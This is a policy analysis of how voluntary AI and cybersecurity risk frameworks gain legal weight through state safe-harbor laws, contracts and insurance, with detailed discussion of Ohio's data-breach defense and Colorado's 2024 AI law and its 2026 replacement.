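# How Voluntary AI Risk Frameworks Become Law Through Safe Harbors, Procurement and Insurance

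## How a voluntary framework acquires legal force

A voluntary framework is a published set of risk management practices that no law requires anyone to follow. The best-known American framework for artificial intelligence is the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. NIST is a measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce and does not regulate.

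Other bodies can attach consequences to a voluntary framework. A state legislature can offer a defense in court to companies that follow it. A government agency can write it into a purchase contract, and an insurer can decline to cover a business that has no comparable framework in place. How much this changes a company's conduct depends on both the legal device and the framework's text, since a court or a buyer can enforce only what the drafters wrote.

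### The AI RMF and its missing pass marks

Congress called for an AI risk management framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST developed it through a request for information, three workshops and two public drafts. The first part of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) explains how to think about risk, which it defines as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences. It also lists the qualities of a trustworthy AI system, such as reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness. The second part contains the Core, a set of desired outcomes grouped into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

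Govern covers the organization as a whole: its policies, lines of responsibility, training and dealings with suppliers. The other three functions can apply to a particular AI system. Under Map, the organization works out what the system is for, whom it could affect and what might go wrong. Under Measure, it tests for those risks and tracks them. Under Manage, it decides what to do about them, which can include accepting a risk, passing it to someone else or switching the system off.

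The tables in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divide the functions into 19 categories, and those categories into 72 subcategories. The category Map 1, for example, covers understanding a system's context. One of its six subcategories, Map 1.5, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented."

Under that wording, a company that accepts a lot of risk satisfies Map 1.5 as fully as a cautious one, provided it wrote its risk tolerance down. That tolerance then applies throughout the rest of the Core. Measure 2.6, the main subcategory on safety, calls for a demonstration that the system is safe and that its remaining risk stays within the tolerance the company set for itself.

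NIST's AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance," and it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. Under the framework, organizations should follow existing legal or industry limits where there are any, and otherwise define a "reasonable" tolerance of their own. They may apply some categories and leave out others. The closest NIST comes to a hard limit is its advice that where a system poses unacceptable risks, for example because catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should cease until the organization can manage them. NIST gives no test for when risks are unacceptable, so the developer still decides whether its own system poses them.

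Early on, NIST asked for comments on a design made up of the Core, Profiles and Tiers, which are the grades that organizations give themselves under NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework. The final AI RMF kept only the Core and Profiles, which adapt the Core to a particular setting or technology. The Generative AI Profile of 2024, for example, adds a list of risks specific to that technology. Tiers might not have set a pass mark anyway. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, points out that one company's "Tier 1" cannot be measurably equated with another's, and that the tier numbers do not track how often systems fail.

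Choi, a professor of law and computer science, traces the missing thresholds to NIST's earlier difficulty in setting software standards. The Brooks Act of 1965 gave NIST, then the National Bureau of Standards, the job of recommending uniform standards for federal computing. NIST issued 27 in the first ten years, mostly on simple matters such as punch cards, magnetic tape and codes for counties. It issued 97 more in the following decade and took on harder subjects, including programming languages and encryption. But it never found a meaningful consensus on higher-level software standards, and the government has since withdrawn nearly all of the standards NIST did issue. On Choi's account, NIST moved to open-ended frameworks because experts did not agree on anything firmer. If that is right, a second edition of the AI RMF will not easily supply the thresholds. Choi does see "real promise" in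 the benchmarks, test methods and metrics NIST has planned for AI, if it completes them.

### ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable counterpart

It is hard for a company to prove that it follows a NIST framework because the frameworks have no pass marks. The law firm Vorys warned clients of this difficulty in *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, which discusses NIST's cybersecurity frameworks. Those frameworks have no standard certification process.

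Independent auditors can check a company against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue a certificate. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published the standard in December 2023. It is the first management system standard for AI, according to ISO/IEC (2023). A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes by which an organization runs some part of its business. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the auditors, followed in July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

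The wording is firmer than NIST's. India has adopted an identical text, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), and its main clauses state what an organization "shall" do: adopt an AI policy, assess risks by a method that gives comparable results each time, assess its systems' effects on individuals and societies, and document the results. An annex lists reference controls, which are specific measures for reducing risk. The organization compares its own controls with that list and writes a "statement of applicability" justifying each control it includes or leaves out.

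The requirements are less strict than their wording suggests. An organization sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and its own management approves whatever risk remains. A certificate is therefore good evidence that the organization has a working process for managing AI risk, but much weaker evidence that its AI is safe.

### What courts do without a statute

Frameworks can affect a lawsuit even if no statute mentions them. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm. Reasonable care has no fixed definition, so courts often look to what others in the same business do.

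*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the classic decision on whether following common practice is enough to show reasonable care. In March 1928, the tugs Montrose and Hooper were towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York when each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast that would have sent prudent masters into shelter, and four other tows had already put in at the Delaware Breakwater because of an earlier, milder forecast. The two tugs missed the later broadcast because their masters' private radios were out of order and the owner had supplied none. Although only one towing line supplied radios, Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable. He wrote that common practice is usually a fair guide to prudence, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged," and the courts have the final say on what care requires. The case did not strictly need so broad a rule, because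 some tugs did carry radios and there was no settled custom against them.

Plaintiffs can also use custom as evidence against a defendant. In *Trimarco v. Klein*, a 1982 New York case in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*, the injured man had ordinary glass in his bathtub enclosure and relied on evidence that shatterproof glass was becoming standard.

The AI RMF is not quite a custom, because it records what an agency recommends rather than what companies do. Courts have also admitted such recommendations as evidence. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, Fryc cites a 2012 federal decision from Florida under which advisory guidelines are relevant to the standard of care but not conclusive. Fryc also writes that courts are already using frameworks like the AI RMF to define reasonable care. That claim is better read as a prediction,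 because the two negligence decisions cited for it date from 2000 and 2012, well before the AI RMF existed.

Choi would expect evidence that a company followed a framework to carry little weight. In Choi's view, a framework that dictates no particular conduct cannot supply an objective standard of care, and a company can often "adopt" one by writing up what it already does. Choi is nearly as doubtful that ignoring a framework proves carelessness, because there is no clear evidence that companies that do so have worse outcomes. Choi seems right that such a framework is a poor standard for judging care, but may underestimate how much it would matter to a jury that a company had plainly never considered the risks at all.

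Product liability adds another route. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Courts in most American states admit industry standards as evidence of whether a product was defective, Fryc reports. But compliance offers limited protection to a company that knows its product is unsafe despite meeting the standard, as a Tennessee case over a minivan shows.

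In *Jeremy Flax et al. v. DaimlerChrysler Corporation et al*, Justice Holder (2008) wrote for the Tennessee Supreme Court that compliance with regulations or industry practice is evidence that a manufacturer was not reckless, but does not protect one that knows compliance is not enough. In 2001 a pickup truck had hit a Dodge Grand Caravan from behind. The front passenger's seat collapsed backward, and the passenger's head struck an eight-month-old boy, who died the next day. DaimlerChrysler pointed out that its seatbacks exceeded the federal strength standard and were similar to those of other manufacturers. The plaintiffs showed that the company had received reports of injured children since the mid-1980s. The former head of its minivan safety team testified that the team had judged the seats inadequate in 1993, and that he was then ordered to destroy the minutes. The court upheld $13,367,345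 in punitive damages. A dissenting justice saw a genuine debate among engineers about how strong a seatback should be. Holder answered that a jury could accept that such a debate existed and still find these seats too weak to fall within it.

The decision has a drawback for companies that use the AI RMF, because the framework's Map and Measure functions produce written records of the dangers they find. Those records help a company that acted on the dangers, but a claimant could use them against one that did not, much as the family in Tennessee used the safety team's findings.

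### Seven legal devices

Lawmakers, buyers and insurers can give a framework more weight than a court would on its own. The table starts with how courts ordinarily treat a framework, then lists the devices roughly from weakest to strongest. The last two are hard to rank because their force depends on how much the company needs the contract or the insurance.

| Device | Who must prove what | What the company gains |
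|---|---|---|
| Evidence of reasonable care | The claimant proves carelessness; the company may point to the framework in reply | An argument that the court is free to reject |
| Rebuttable presumption | The company shows conformity; the claimant must then disprove the presumed fact, such as reasonable care | A head start, which strong evidence can overcome |
| Affirmative defense | The company proves conformity and any other conditions | The claim fails even if the claimant proves the violation |
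| Disclosure duty | The enforcer proves that the company published nothing, or something false | Freedom to choose its practices, so long as it reports them |
| Direct mandate | The enforcer proves that the company has no conforming program | No reward, only the absence of a penalty |
| Contract clause | The company often vouches for its conformity first; the buyer proves any breach | The contract and the payments under it |
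| Underwriting condition | The company satisfies the insurer before cover begins; in a later dispute the insurer usually has to prove that its answers were false | Insurance, or a lower premium |

Rebuttable presumptions and affirmative defenses are both forms of safe harbor, a legal rule that reduces or removes liability for those who meet stated conditions. With a rebuttable presumption, a company shows that it conformed to the framework, and the court then assumes something in its favor until the other side disproves it. In Tennessee, meeting the federal standard entitled DaimlerChrysler to a presumption that the minivan was not unreasonably dangerous, but evidence of what the company knew rebutted it. According to Fryc, a Washington State bill, HB 2157, would give a similar presumption to companies that deploy AI under a risk management framework conforming to the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001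 or a similarly rigorous framework.

An affirmative defense places a heavier burden on the company but gives it stronger protection. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* chapter is the usual model. It lets a business that suffers a data breach defeat a tort claim over inadequate security, such as a negligence claim, if the business proves that it kept to a written program that "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework and suited its size and risks. The claimant cannot argue that the framework was outdated. Judge Learned Hand could hold a whole industry to a higher standard than its own, but here the legislature has largely set the standard in advance, leaving the parties to dispute whether the company conformed.

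Much then depends on how closely a law requires a company to follow the framework. Laws often qualify the requirement with "reasonably" or "substantially". These words would matter less if the frameworks set thresholds for compliance. Because they don't, a judge may have to decide whether a company reasonably conformed to a document that left most of the choices to the company. Choi finds it hard to believe that lawmakers treat compliance with such a document as proof of reasonable care.

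Some laws require companies to disclose their use of a framework or to adopt one, rather than rewarding them for doing so. California's frontier AI law requires developers of the most capable models to disclose whether and how far they incorporate national and international standards. A developer that uses little of them could comply by reporting that. Montana goes further in one narrow field, requiring companies that deploy AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that takes outside standards into account. This is a much weaker requirement than following those standards.

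Contract clauses and underwriting conditions need no legislation. A buyer can demand conformity with any document, at any level of strictness, and can refuse to pay or end the contract if the supplier falls short. An insurer can do much the same through its application form and policy terms. Both can change their demands when the contract or policy is renewed, which is much quicker than amending a statute.

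### The lock-in question

A law or contract can give an outside document legal force by naming it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. A static reference fixes one version, so a clause naming "AI RMF 1.0" would still mean the 2023 text after NIST replaced it. A dynamic reference brings in later versions automatically. The Ohio Revised Code uses dynamic references for most of the frameworks it lists and gives businesses one year to conform to a revision.

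The danger is lock-in, where a framework's content keeps its legal force after better content is available. This would matter most for advanced AI systems, whose risks NIST could describe only in general terms in 2023. If a safe harbor relies on the 2023 text, companies have a legal reason to follow it but no extra legal reason to do more. A court would also be less free than Hand was to rule that they had fallen behind.

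If legislators left a static reference unchanged after a better version came out, that would be fairly direct evidence that this is happening. So would a ruling that protected a company for following the named text while it ignored a safer practice its competitors had adopted. If a standards body softened or delayed a revision because of the liability now attached to it, that would be harder to detect but at least as serious.

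Evidence against lock-in would include revised frameworks taking legal effect on schedule and companies changing their practices as a result. It would also include laws that accept equivalent frameworks, legislatures that replace outdated references, and buyers or insurers that raise their requirements at renewal. A promise to update is much weaker evidence, because almost any drafter would agree to one. For example, a 2023 federal plan for a software safe harbor, quoted in Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* (2023), provided that the safe harbor "must evolve over time." A dynamic reference, which automatically adopts the latest version of a framework, also brings bad revisions into law along with good ones, and NIST is now revising the AI RMF.

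The AI RMF prescribes so little that a company can adopt almost any new safety practice and still conform, which makes lock-in look unlikely. But a company that adopts no new practices may also conform. If so, the law preserves each company's freedom to set its own threshold, and a new edition of the framework would change little unless it ruled something out.

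## Ohio's cybersecurity defense and the laws that copied it

Ohio was the first state to protect companies from data breach lawsuits if they followed a recognized cybersecurity framework. Its Data Protection Act took effect on November 2, 2018. The act does not deal with AI, but it has had more time to show results than any other law of its kind.

### What the Ohio act covers

The act's affirmative defense applies only to tort claims brought under Ohio law or in an Ohio court. Torts are civil wrongs other than breaches of contract, and the usual one in data breach cases is negligence.

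Many other claims fall outside the defense. Customers can still sue for breach of contract, and shareholders can sue under securities law. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's survey of these statutes, *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025), lists three large data breach settlements from 2024. The largest, for $350 million, came from a securities case against Alphabet, Google's parent company.

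Under the Ohio Revised Code, a company's written cybersecurity program can conform to any of six frameworks or a combination of them. NIST publishes three of them, the Cybersecurity Framework and two more detailed sets of controls, one of which many defense contractors must also follow. The others are FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services; the Critical Security Controls from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS); and the ISO/IEC 27000 family of information security standards.

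Companies in regulated industries such as health care and banking can rely instead on the federal security rules for their industry, but their program must conform to all of those rules. Companies that follow the payment card industry's standard can also qualify, but only if they conform to one of the six frameworks as well. The law firm ZwillGen saw no reason to use this option, since conforming to one framework is enough on its own.

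The act gives five factors for judging whether a program's scale is appropriate: the company's size and complexity, its activities, the sensitivity of its data, the cost and availability of security tools, and the company's resources. A dental practice can therefore have a much smaller program than a hospital chain. But the act does not rank the factors, so a court would have to decide how far a shortage of money excuses a missing safeguard.

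Tony Sager, a senior vice president at CIS, reads "reasonably conforms" generously. In Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick*, he says the law calls for a planned program of improvement that follows a framework, because nobody carries out all of CIS's recommendations within six months. That is a sensible view of security work, but it also means a company could claim the defense before putting important safeguards in place.

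Companies have one year from the publication of a revised framework to conform to it. NIST published version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework on February 26, 2024, so companies relying on it had until February 26, 2025. If a company combines frameworks and two of them change, it has until a year after the later revision to conform to both. Read literally, this rule would give a company almost two years to conform to the first revision if the second came eleven months later.

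### What other states changed

Utah and Connecticut passed their own versions in 2021. Utah's is the more generous, accepting the same frameworks as Ohio's but also letting a company qualify with its own "reasonable security program" if it meets certain requirements. The defense also extends beyond tort and covers claims that a company responded badly to a breach or failed to notify victims properly, as the law firm Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws that Provide Affirmative Defenses* (2024) explains.

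A Utah company loses the defense if it had actual notice of a threat and did not take known remedies within a reasonable time. A risk assessment does not count as actual notice. That rule eases the problem DaimlerChrysler faced in the minivan case, where the plaintiffs used the safety team's findings against the company. But a company might find a serious weakness in an assessment, leave it unfixed and still keep the defense.

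Connecticut's law protects companies only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses. State Senator Joan Hartley, whose committee sponsored the bill, told Government Technology that trial lawyers had objected to a full defense as unfair to plaintiffs. The law does not protect companies guilty of gross negligence or willful misconduct. When a framework is revised, companies have six months to conform, a deadline Hartley defended by citing the pace of technological change.

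Iowa followed Ohio's model in 2023 but added a spending test. A company must spend at least as much on its cybersecurity program as its "maximum probable loss," which Wilson Elser describes as the possible damage multiplied by its probability. According to Quinn Emanuel, a company expecting $5 million in probable losses would have to spend at least $5 million. Apart from the legal defense, that spending would pay for itself only if it prevented the entire loss, so few companies are likely to find the offer attractive.

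In 2025, Texas passed SB 2610, which covers businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Like Connecticut's law, it protects them only from punitive damages, according to *Cyber Safe Harbor Laws* by the compliance software company Hyperproof. The Texas law replaces Ohio's five factors with fixed tiers based on the number of employees, so the owner of a 15-person firm can see what the law requires without guessing how a judge would weigh the firm's resources.

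| Law | Type of protection | Frameworks named | Time to conform to a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Affirmative defense to tort claims | Six frameworks, federal security rules, or the payment card standard plus one of the six | One year |
| Utah, 2021 | Affirmative defense to tort and some other claims | Ohio's list, or the company's own reasonable program | One year |
| Connecticut, 2021 | No punitive damages in tort claims | Six frameworks, federal security rules, or the payment card standard plus another framework | Six months |
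| Iowa, 2023 | Affirmative defense to tort claims, with a spending test | Much the same as Ohio's list | One year |
| Tennessee privacy law, 2023 | Affirmative defense to claims under the privacy law | NIST Privacy Framework, or other documented privacy policies | Two years |
| Texas SB 2610, 2025 | No punitive damages, for businesses with fewer than 250 employees | Under 20 employees: password policies and training. 20 to 99: CIS's basic controls. 100 to 249: a full framework | One year, or the revision's own start date if later |

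Oklahoma has a version for hospitals only. Congress took a different approach in a 2021 health care law, which requires regulators to consider a company's existing security practices when they investigate a breach. A company that has followed a recognized framework for at least 12 months can expect lower fines and shorter audits, according to tenfold's *US Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws by State*. The 12-month condition stops companies from claiming credit for a framework they adopted only after an attack.

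### Tennessee and Privacy Framework 1.1

Tennessee's Information Protection Act applies Ohio's idea to privacy. Locke Lord's *More Safe Harbor Protections* (2023) covers it as one of three new safe harbor laws. The act regulates how larger companies collect and use personal data, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defense if it follows a written privacy program that reasonably conforms to the NIST Privacy Framework or to other documented policies for protecting consumers' privacy.

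The act names version 1.0 of the framework, which NIST published in January 2020, but also requires companies to keep up with revisions. As enacted, it gives them two years from a revision's publication date. NIST (2026) released version 1.1 on December 8, 2026, so companies that rely on the framework have until December 8, 2028, to update. A company still following version 1.0 could not use the defense for violations after that date. The deadline would have been December 8, 2027, under Ohio's rule and June 8, 2027, under Connecticut's.

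The revision keeps the Privacy Framework's five functions (Identify, Govern, Control, Communicate and Protect) and makes the framework easier to use alongside the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST's public draft of April 2025 also added a section on AI and privacy, an example of how AI guidance can gain legal weight in a state whose legislators never voted on it.

Most of the delay in Tennessee comes from NIST rather than the legislature. Almost seven years passed between the two versions, and the two-year grace period brings the total to almost nine. A six-month grace period would still have left the 2020 text in force for more than seven years. This kind of clause sets a deadline for companies but does not make NIST revise its framework sooner.

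In 2024 Tennessee passed another law that protects companies without requiring them to follow any framework. It bars class actions over a cybersecurity incident unless the company caused the incident through gross negligence or willful and wanton misconduct. Quinn Emanuel considers it probably the most protective such law in the country. Wilson Elser points out that people can still sue individually, but few victims of a data breach lose enough to justify the cost. A Tennessee company might adopt a cybersecurity framework to help show that it was not grossly negligent, but it has less reason to do so than a company in Ohio.

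### What is known about results

Eight years on, there is little evidence that companies have used the Ohio defense in court. State Senator Bob Hackett, who co-sponsored the act, told Government Technology several years after it passed that he knew of no case that had tested it. The legal database Counsel Stack links only two decisions, both from 2025, to the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements* (2018), the section that creates the defense. There may be others, since databases miss some rulings and settlements often leave no public reasoning.

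In one of the two, *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Comm* (2025), the plaintiffs relied on the act. The Ohio Lottery Commission had detected a data breach in December 2023, and players sued over the exposure of their personal information. They argued that the act implied a duty to keep data secure, since it offers a defense to claims of failing to do so. The Court of Claims of Ohio rejected this argument because the act expressly creates no private right of action, meaning no new right for individuals to sue. The commission won dismissal on other grounds, without relying on the defense. The ruling has limited bearing on private companies because it concerned a state agency.

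In the other decision, a federal court in Ohio dismissed several claims against CBIZ Benefits & Insurance Services but let the negligence claim proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *CBIZ Benefits Beats Some Privacy Claims in Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025). Employees of the company's clients had sued after a cyberattack. Bloomberg Law's *Bon Secours Data Breach Negligence Suit Survives Dismissal Bid* (2025) reported that a month later, another federal judge in the state allowed negligence and implied contract claims against a hospital network. The Ohio defense would not cover the contract claim.

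Neither ruling shows that the defense is weak, because at that early stage courts generally assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, and a company has not yet had the chance to prove that its program conformed. But the need for that proof makes it harder for the act to deter some suits and help courts dispose of others more promptly, which Ohio's Legislative Service Commission expected it to do. A company that has to gather evidence about its whole security program before it can win will already have paid for much of a lawsuit.

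Sager told Government Technology that it was unclear how many companies were improving their security because of these laws. No study appears to have measured whether the Ohio act led more companies to use frameworks or reduced breaches.

The closest thing to adoption data is a survey from Indiana, which has no such law. *Defining "Reasonable" Cybersecurity* (Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, 2023) reported complete responses from 197 of the more than 3,000 organizations contacted, or about 6%. About 30% of respondents said their organization used an outside framework when making security decisions, and another 34% were unsure. Reported use was 48% among organizations with more than 50 employees and 17% among smaller ones. Of those using a framework, 59% used NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, or roughly 18% of all respondents.

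The true rates in Indiana were probably lower. The sample had far too many large organizations, and organizations worried about security may have been more likely to answer. A similar survey in Ohio before and after 2018 would have been a useful but imperfect test of the act. Many companies run one security program across several states, which would partly hide any effect of the Ohio law.

There is too little evidence to say confidently that these laws change what companies do. The spread of Ohio's model shows only that legislators like it. The act may still have worked without leaving much evidence, by discouraging lawsuits or helping security staff argue for a bigger budget.

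### The argument over incentives

Supporters value these laws because they encourage better security without requiring it. Hartley said Connecticut did not want to mandate cybersecurity programs but "wanted to coach them along." Sager expects incentives to pass more easily than regulations, which industry often resists. Hackett argued that the Ohio act would help businesses defend against frivolous lawsuits, though he gave no examples of such suits over data breaches.

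Ohio lets businesses choose among several frameworks, which Shackelford and colleagues see as a particular advantage. In 2020, Indiana's attorney general proposed a safe harbor that accepted only NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and they attribute the proposal's failure partly to that rigidity. Ohio's approach suits businesses that already use another framework, but it also lets a company pick whichever one demands the least.

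Critics worry that companies will adopt programs that look good on paper but change little in practice. Governor Ron DeSantis raised a similar objection when he vetoed Florida's bill in 2024, warning that it would encourage companies to do the minimum and could leave consumers without adequate recourse. West Virginia's governor also vetoed a bill that year, but because of its possible effect on claims against social media companies.

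Ohio's act partly addresses this by requiring a company to comply with its program as well as write one. How much this helps depends on the framework. CIS's controls set out specific safeguards, so an expert can check whether a company has them. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework describes broad outcomes, so a company could write an undemanding program and comply with it fully.

The defense's effect on victims is harder to justify. If a company proves the defense in Ohio, people whose data it lost cannot recover damages in tort, even if they can show that a reasonable company would have done more. Connecticut's law avoids this by leaving ordinary damages available, but that gives companies a weaker incentive to follow a cybersecurity framework.

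*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations with outdated cyber defenses, calls for more liability instead. It proposes statutory standards for negligence and letting people sue companies that lose their data after failing to follow reasonable security practices. It also recommends subsidies for organizations that cannot afford good security.

Greater liability can make a safe harbor more effective. A legal defense gives companies little incentive if they don't expect to lose in court, and the Ohio act did not make breach suits easier to bring. California lets people affected by certain breaches claim between $100 and $750 per violation. An Ohio-style defense to those claims would give companies a much stronger reason to adopt a framework, but it would also take more away from victims.

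## Colorado's conformity rule and its replacement

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad AI law, Senate Bill (SB) 24-205. It gave companies legal reasons to follow the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, much as Ohio's act had done for cybersecurity frameworks. But the law never took effect. The legislature postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with SB 26-189, which starts on January 1, 2027, and names neither framework.

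### How the 2024 law used frameworks

SB 24-205 was about discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and similar matters. It required developers, which make these systems, and deployers, which use them, to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. An employer that buys software to rank job applicants, for example, is a deployer. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law.

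In *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon described the Colorado law's rebuttable presumptions and affirmative defense together as "strong safe harbors." The presumptions and the defense worked quite differently, though, and the law also imposed a duty to manage risk, which was not a safe harbor.

That duty fell on deployers, which had to run a risk management program for their high-risk systems. The program had to be reasonable in light of the latest version of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognized framework about as strict as the law. The attorney general could designate further frameworks. As in Ohio, what was reasonable also depended on the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt if they met conditions such as not training the system on their own data.

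If the attorney general sued a deployer, the court would presume that the deployer had met its general duty of reasonable care, provided it had complied with all of the law's specific duties for deployers. Running a risk program was one of these. HR Dive reported that deployers also had to assess each system's impact every year and within 90 days of any modification, tell consumers about the AI, and publish a statement about the systems they used. A company could therefore follow the AI RMF closely and still not earn the presumption. Developers had a separate presumption, which did not depend on frameworks because developers did not have to run a risk program.

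Both developers and deployers could use the affirmative defense if they met two conditions. The company had to discover and cure the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review. It also had to otherwise comply with the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another accepted framework. Texas passed a similar defense in 2025.

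Suppose an employer with 300 staff uses AI to rank job applicants. It runs a good program based on the AI RMF but forgets its annual impact assessment. The employer has met the program duty, but it cannot claim the presumption because it missed the assessment. If an internal review finds the lapse and the employer completes the assessment, it can raise the affirmative defense.

The presumption and the defense applied only in cases brought by the attorney general. A rejected job applicant could still sue under existing discrimination law, and the employer could not block the claim by showing that it conformed to a framework. This limit made Colorado's law easier to justify than Ohio's, which can leave victims of a data breach without tort damages.

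The law required a company to comply with a framework to use the defense, but only to be reasonable in light of one to meet the program duty. Since the AI RMF has no pass/fail criteria, a company planning to rely on the defense might have preferred ISO/IEC 42001, which offers certification.

As written, SB 24-205 guarded against lock-in better than Ohio's act does. Its reference to the AI RMF automatically covered each new edition, and companies got no grace period to adapt. The attorney general could also recognize a better framework without waiting for NIST or the legislature. But no court or regulator ever applied these provisions.

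### Delay, a lawsuit and federal pressure

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 with reservations, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*. The legislature tried and failed to amend the law in its 2025 session, according to DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*. In a special session that August, lawmakers delayed the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Polis then convened a working group to write a replacement.

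In February 2026, during the delay, the AI auditing firm BABL AI updated *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024) to say that the law's substance had not changed and that deployers still needed risk management programs. That was correct at the time, but Colorado removed the duty three months later. A company that had built a program only to satisfy Colorado had wasted its money.

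In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that criticized Colorado's by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so it directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones and withhold some federal broadband money from the states responsible. Congress has also considered bills that would override state AI laws.

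The order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, the more unusual task of explaining when federal law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The White House argued that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could force a model to give false results, which would deceive the people relying on them. This argument is fairly weak, because an employer can often avoid discriminating by changing how it uses a score, or by dropping the tool, without making any output false. It is also a little strange that the White House singled out a law that relied so heavily on a federal agency's own framework.

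In April 2026 xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued to block SB 24-205. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order against enforcement on April 27. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer. Governor Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, less than seven weeks before the old law was due to take effect.

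Federal pressure and the lawsuit probably sped up the repeal more than they caused it. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that lawmakers had been working to revise the law since 2024, and they had postponed it before Trump signed the order. The working group's draft bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), dates from March, before xAI sued.

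The lawsuit has left some doubt about the new law's start date. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that the case could delay it. Mills described enforcement as still suspended in October in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). But xAI had challenged the older law, and on November 20 Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1 as the date for companies to be ready in *A view from DC* (2026).

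SB 26-189 gives the federal government fewer grounds for a challenge, since it mainly requires companies to explain their decisions rather than prevent biased ones. It could still be challenged, because Trump's order also objected to state laws that compel AI companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and the new law mostly imposes disclosure duties.

### What the new act requires

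The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences decisions about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. Developers must tell deployers a system's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limitations and how to monitor it. Deployers must notify people that they use such a system.

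If the result is bad for someone, such as a rejected job application, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. The person can correct factual errors in the data and ask for a human to review the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable. Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years.

The law firm Davis Polk counts mandatory risk management programs, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care among the "most controversial elements" that the new act leaves out. Dropping these provisions also removed the references to voluntary AI risk frameworks.

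| Provision in SB 24-205 | Role of the frameworks | What SB 26-189 has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's risk management program | The program had to be reasonable in light of a framework | Notices, explanations and human review, with no program required |
| Presumption of reasonable care | Indirect, because the program was one of several conditions | No general duty of reasonable care, so nothing to presume |
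| Affirmative defense | The company had to comply with a framework and cure the violation | 60 days to cure after a notice from the attorney general, until 2030 |
| Attorney general's power to designate frameworks | A way to add newer or better ones | A general power to make rules that implement and clarify the act |

The cure period replaces much of what the old defense offered, on easier terms. A company no longer has to find the violation itself or comply with any framework. It can wait for the attorney general's notice and then fix the problem. The attorney general can refuse this chance if the company violates the act knowingly or repeatedly, or if no cure is possible. An early version of the 2024 bill combined a 60-day cure period with the framework defense, according to a Colorado General Assembly summary (2024). The new cure period expires on January 1, 2030, after which companies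 will have neither protection unless the legislature acts.

The act also states in two places that complying with it is no defense to a violation of any other law, so a deployer that sends every notice on time can still lose a discrimination suit.

Enforcement may be light. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the act's first budget year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

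The AI RMF could still matter in Colorado even though the act does not name it. In a discrimination suit over an automated decision, the court must decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. The act voids most contract clauses that would shift one company's share of the liability to the other, although companies can still insure against it. A developer that had tested its system for bias under the AI RMF could use its test records to argue that more of the fault was the deployer's.

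### The attorney general's draft rules

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027. His department published a first draft on August 11 and a revised one on October 6, then held a hearing on October 26.

The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), incorporates by reference two outside standards, neither of which is an AI risk management framework. One is a set of web accessibility guidelines, which the draft gives as an example of the standards companies should follow when they post their notices online. The reference is static because the draft specifies the December 12, 2024 version of the guidelines and excludes later amendments.

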